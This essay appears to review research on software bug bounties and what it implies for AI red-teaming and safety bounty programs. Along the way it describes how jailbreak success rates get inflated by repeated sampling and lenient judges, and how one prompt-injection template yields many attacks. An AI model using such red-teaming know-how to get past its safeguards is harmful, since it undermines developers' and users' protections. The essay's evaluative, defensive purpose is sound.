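Most bounties begin with a rush of reports. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programs on HackerOne and found that weekly discoveries fell roughly in proportion to t^(−0.4), where t is the time since launch. On that curve, a program gets about 40% as many valid reports in its tenth week as in its first, and about 16% as many in its hundredth.

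Walshe and Simpson thought that discoveries stayed fairly constant after the first rush. The two results are easier to reconcile than they seem because the decline slows over time. Discoveries fall by only 24% between the fiftieth week and the hundredth, which would be hard to see on a chart of total reports. Using HackerOne's private data from 2014 to 2020, Sridhar and Ng also found that programs received fewer valid reports as they aged. They suggest a company can offset the decline by giving testers more code to attack.

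A small group of people submits a large share of the reports. According to a figure that Sridhar and Ng cite, the top 7% of testers submitted nearly 40% of valid reports. In Walshe and Simpson's data, the top 100 people on HackerOne had submitted 40,690 of almost 72,000 reports, and the top five alone had submitted nearly 10%. The typical person who earned a Chrome or Firefox bounty earned only one.

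Yet a company can't replace the program by hiring the top five testers. Maillart and colleagues found that each tester runs out of things to find in a given program, because people look for flaws in their own way and can't easily change it. In their data, doubling the number of testers was associated with 2.14 times as many bugs. This may overstate the benefit of a crowd, since a program with many easy bugs would attract more people anyway.

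### Does higher pay help?

Sridhar and Ng estimated that a 10% increase in bounties brought only 1% to 2% more valid reports. They took this to mean that small companies can benefit from a bounty program without paying much. Ng worked at HackerOne, which sells bounty programs to such companies, but the result fits surveys in which many testers say they mainly want to learn or build a career.

Their data did not include severity, and Google's experience suggests that severity matters. In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010 but left rewards in its lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), by Wang, Banchio and colleagues at Google, compares the reports from before and after the change.

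| Kind of report | Per month before | Per month after | Change in number | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.88 | 15.33 | +55% | +230% |
| Exceptional quality | 1.50 | 4.67 | +211% | +157% |

Reports about the most important systems also rose, by three a month. There was no significant change in Google's programs that had not raised their rewards. The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a few were unusually productive, and existing testers shifted to more valuable targets.

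The numbers are small. Google also launched a separate cloud bounty in the same period, but the results were similar without the cloud reports. Google's reviewers decided which reports were exceptional, and their standards could have changed along with the rewards. Still, this is the best evidence that paying much more for serious flaws brings in more reports of them.

### What should carry over to AI?

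In AI red-teaming programs too, a few participants almost certainly make most of the finds. A small minority of Anthropic's crowdworkers produced most of the attacks, and a few contestants won much of the prize money in Gray Swan's 2025 contest. A developer that advertises thousands of testers may therefore depend on a few dozen, and its program can become much weaker when they leave.

AI programs should also see an early rush of reports, but the later decline is harder to interpret. A software bug is usually gone once the company fixes it, whereas a jailbreak may work again with different wording. A fall in reports could therefore mean that the model is safer, that testers have lost interest, or that they have moved to another company's new program. Developers also replace their models every few months, which may start a new rush each time.

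Cost per flaw is the least useful comparison because it depends on what counts as a separate flaw. Gray Swan's prompt injection contest showed that one template can produce dozens of successful attacks. A company could make its bounty look far cheaper by counting each success as a different flaw.

Google's result on higher pay is promising for AI, but Wang and colleagues deliberately ended their main analysis in 2024, before many people used AI to write reports. A large pay increase today would attract both skilled testers and people who submit AI-written guesses. Raising only the top rewards, as Google did, makes sense for AI programs as long as they also require strong evidence.

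### Do outsiders find what attackers would find?

A bounty is most valuable when it catches a flaw that attackers would have found before the company's staff did. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*. They collected more than 31,000 valid security reports on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Outsiders sent 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones.

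Outsiders and staff found significantly different kinds of vulnerabilities, in different parts of the browsers, and outsiders reported more of the critical ones. These findings support the claim that bounties add to internal testing, although they can't show that staff would never have found a particular bug.

The researchers then counted how often a second person independently reported the same vulnerability. In the versions that ordinary people use, this happened to about 9% of vulnerabilities, which took an average of 74 to 81 days to fix. The low figure suggests that staff would not soon have found most of these bugs themselves, which supports bounties. But it also suggests that attackers might not have found them either, in which case fixing them prevented little harm.

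Atefi and colleagues could identify only 55 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. These were more severe than the ones outsiders reported, and nearly all were in the released browsers, while outsiders also tested development versions. The researchers concluded that bounties should steer people toward the kinds of flaw attackers use. That advice may be right, but the comparison is biased. If outsiders report a dangerous flaw in time, attackers never exploit it, so even a successful program would produce some of this difference between reported and exploited flaws.

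AI companies could do a similar study with little extra work. If five testers who don't know each other report the same jailbreak within a week, an attacker will probably find it too, and the company should fix it first. The company would have to decide when two jailbreaks are the same, but it already has to do this to reject duplicate reports.

### From fixes to less harm

Measuring harm is much more difficult. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that tests of a model's answers can't show what happens when people rely on it at work or in school. They propose using red teaming to identify failures, then field tests to measure how often those failures occur in regular use. NIST's 2024 exercise, which included ordinary users and volunteer attackers, was a small step toward this approach.

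A company with many AI products could test whether a bounty reduces harm by opening the program for a random half of them and comparing the number of incidents in each half over the next year. But if the products share a model, a fix to that model would protect both halves and hide the benefit. The most serious harms, such as a biological attack, are also too rare to compare this way. For those harms, the company could measure how long a skilled team takes to break the safeguards, then fix the flaws found through the bounty and repeat the test with an equally skilled team new to the system.

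### Is AI red teaming "security theater"?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined six red-teaming exercises, including the tests of GPT-4 and Bing Chat, two by Anthropic and the 2023 event at DEF CON. They also surveyed 104 research papers. They concluded that red teaming was useful but that treating it as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater".

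All six exercises the researchers studied found problems, but none led a company to cancel a release. Only three produced public examples of the harmful behaviour. Companies often gave no details of their repairs and had no standard way to report whether a model had improved. No company published the full cost. The researchers also found little agreement on what red teaming was, since the term covered everything from a program that generates test questions to a few experts with months of access.

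The lack of cancelled releases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company that finds a flaw can often delay a feature, restrict access or add a safeguard instead, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 2 and GPT-4o's voice. Testing has also changed release decisions since then. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* notes that Anthropic delayed the public release of Claude Mythos because of what its internal tests showed about the model's hacking ability. The government forced Fable 5 off the market because of outside testers' findings.

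Feffer and colleagues also reported that every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which is a good reason to continue red-teaming. Their criticism of the reporting still holds, because outsiders rarely learn whether a particular fix worked.

Others object that red teams test too narrowly. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that they concentrate on technical flaws in models and neglect much of what the security field has learned about testing whole systems. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current methods. It responded by imitating real attacks on complete products and offered eight lessons from doing so. Testing complete products addresses the complaint about narrowness, but a red team's account of its own experience can't show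 how much safer the products became.

### When can two success rates be compared?

Many claims about safety depend on comparing attack success rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many such comparisons are meaningless. They say a comparison is valid only if the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

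One of their examples is a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The study's method got 392 answers to each forbidden question and was counted as successful if the most promising one was harmful. The rival method got one answer per question. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The 89% may therefore be due almost entirely to the number of attempts.

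Chouldechova and colleagues tested this idea on a small version of Llama 2. They asked it 160 questions from another study 50 times each, without a jailbreak, and got at least one successful answer for 83% of them. In that study, the best of the 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model, and most scored below 60%. The two teams used different software to judge the answers, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, anyone who presents a new jailbreak should first show that it works better than repeating the question without one.

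Errors in judging can create a difference where none exists. If a fraction α of attacks really succeed, the rate that a judge reports will on average be:

- reported rate = (share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − α)

Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two models. On the first model's answers, the judge catches 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, for a reported success rate of 46%. On the second model's answers, it catches 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes, for a reported rate of 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, yet the second looks much less safe.

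The questions can also be flawed. The same set of 160 "harmful" questions included one about how adult content creators manage their online presence. It also had ten about political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues thought an answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them. Answering the others is helpful, but the study counted each answer as a failure.

By these standards, rates from a single contest with hidden model names are reasonably comparable, but rates from different contests generally aren't. Nor are "universal jailbreaks" comparable between Anthropic and OpenAI, which define the term differently. Red teaming can still provide what the researchers call an "existence proof", since one reproducible failure is enough to show that a system can fail.

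### Who does the work, and for how much?

Wachs (2022) compares bounty hunting to gig work in *Making Markets for Information Security*. Testers choose their hours and targets, but they carry most of the risk. A tester who spends a week on a flaw usually earns nothing if someone else has already reported it. Testers may also have to accept the company's view of how serious a flaw is.

Most testers work part-time, and 27% of those on HackerOne were full-time students, according to Sridhar and Ng. Many want a public report to show employers, which can especially help people who lack a degree or live in poorer countries. If a company refuses to publish the report or requires a non-disclosure agreement, these testers lose one of their reasons for doing poorly paid work.

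This system favours people who can search without being sure of pay. A student with free evenings can take that chance more easily than a nurse who might recognise dangerous medical advice. Fixed fees and more time would help. Feffer and colleagues examined six cases and found none in which a crowd of ordinary people had both open-ended instructions and generous resources. The crowds had short tasks and mostly looked for easy failures, so harder ones may have gone untested.

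There is very little evidence on the emotional strain of the work. Anthropic surveyed a small group of people who reread its crowdworkers' conversations, but their answers are almost no help in judging the strain on someone who spends months trying to get a model to produce violent or abusive material and is paid only when they succeed.

### Whose interests shape the results?

The company that runs a program decides what is in scope, which reports are valid and what the public may read. Feffer and colleagues point out that a conflict of interest may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outsiders who would recommend it usually lack the power to block the release.

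In the software market, competition limits this power. Wachs describes testers warning each other about companies that underpay, and HackerOne displays how quickly each company responds and how much it pays. An unhappy tester can move to any of hundreds of other programs. Only a few companies build leading AI models, and fewer pay for jailbreaks, so AI testers have much less choice.

Testers' incentives also distort the results. Testers look where flaws are easy to find and rewards are likely, and few will spend a month unpaid confirming that an old repair still works. Some may sell the flaws they find to criminals. Sridhar and Ng suggest that finance companies might receive fewer reports because stolen bank details are worth more on the black market than stolen social media passwords. Finance companies did receive fewer reports in their data, but the difference was not statistically significant.

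### Which reforms would help?

The forum post on safety bounties proposes that companies publish real examples of accepted and rejected reports, with explanations. This is probably the cheapest useful reform. Testers would waste less time, and outsiders could check whether a company applies its rules consistently. A company would have to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but it could still publish the type of flaw, the decision and the reason. Feffer and colleagues list questions for such reports, including how much risk the company will accept, who is responsible for each repair and how anyone will know it worked.

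The post also recommends higher rewards for the most serious flaws, which Google's results support, and easier entry to private programs. It suggests letting newcomers attack a test system that contains nothing sensitive, with an AI model grading their attempts. Google found that a few productive newcomers mattered a great deal, and a company can't know in advance who they will be. Loyalty schemes like OpenAI's and GitHub's involve a trade-off. Maillart and colleagues advise companies to prioritize recruiting new testers over keeping proven ones, but at Google existing testers also found many more of the valuable flaws after rewards rose.

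Independent judges would address the conflict of interest more directly, but the company would still choose the scope, and judges who see only the submitted reports can't tell what nobody tested.

Audits could go further. Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 proposal for bias and safety bounties, is the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It calls for independent experts to check developers' safety claims using confidential information, including the models' inner workings, training records, internal decisions and staff interviews. An auditor with this access could read rejected bounty reports and check whether fixes had reached every product. Such an audit might also have caught the missing biology classifiers in Anthropic's contractor chats.

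Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The researchers want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, where auditors would have more access and rely less on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception, but the researchers say nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

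Auditors have conflicts of interest too, especially if the company they examine chooses and pays them. The proposal would make them disclose financial ties, require a waiting period before people move between auditing and AI companies, and create a body to oversee auditors. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from demand for audits. An audit also depends on a small team's idea of what to look for, a limitation that led companies to open bounties to the public.

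The forum post ends by suggesting that AI companies study whether their bounties help at all, since "it may turn out this all makes negligible difference". The companies already have most of the data. A company could start by listing every flaw that its own staff found or outsiders reported in the past year, then checking how many both groups found and how many can still be exploited.
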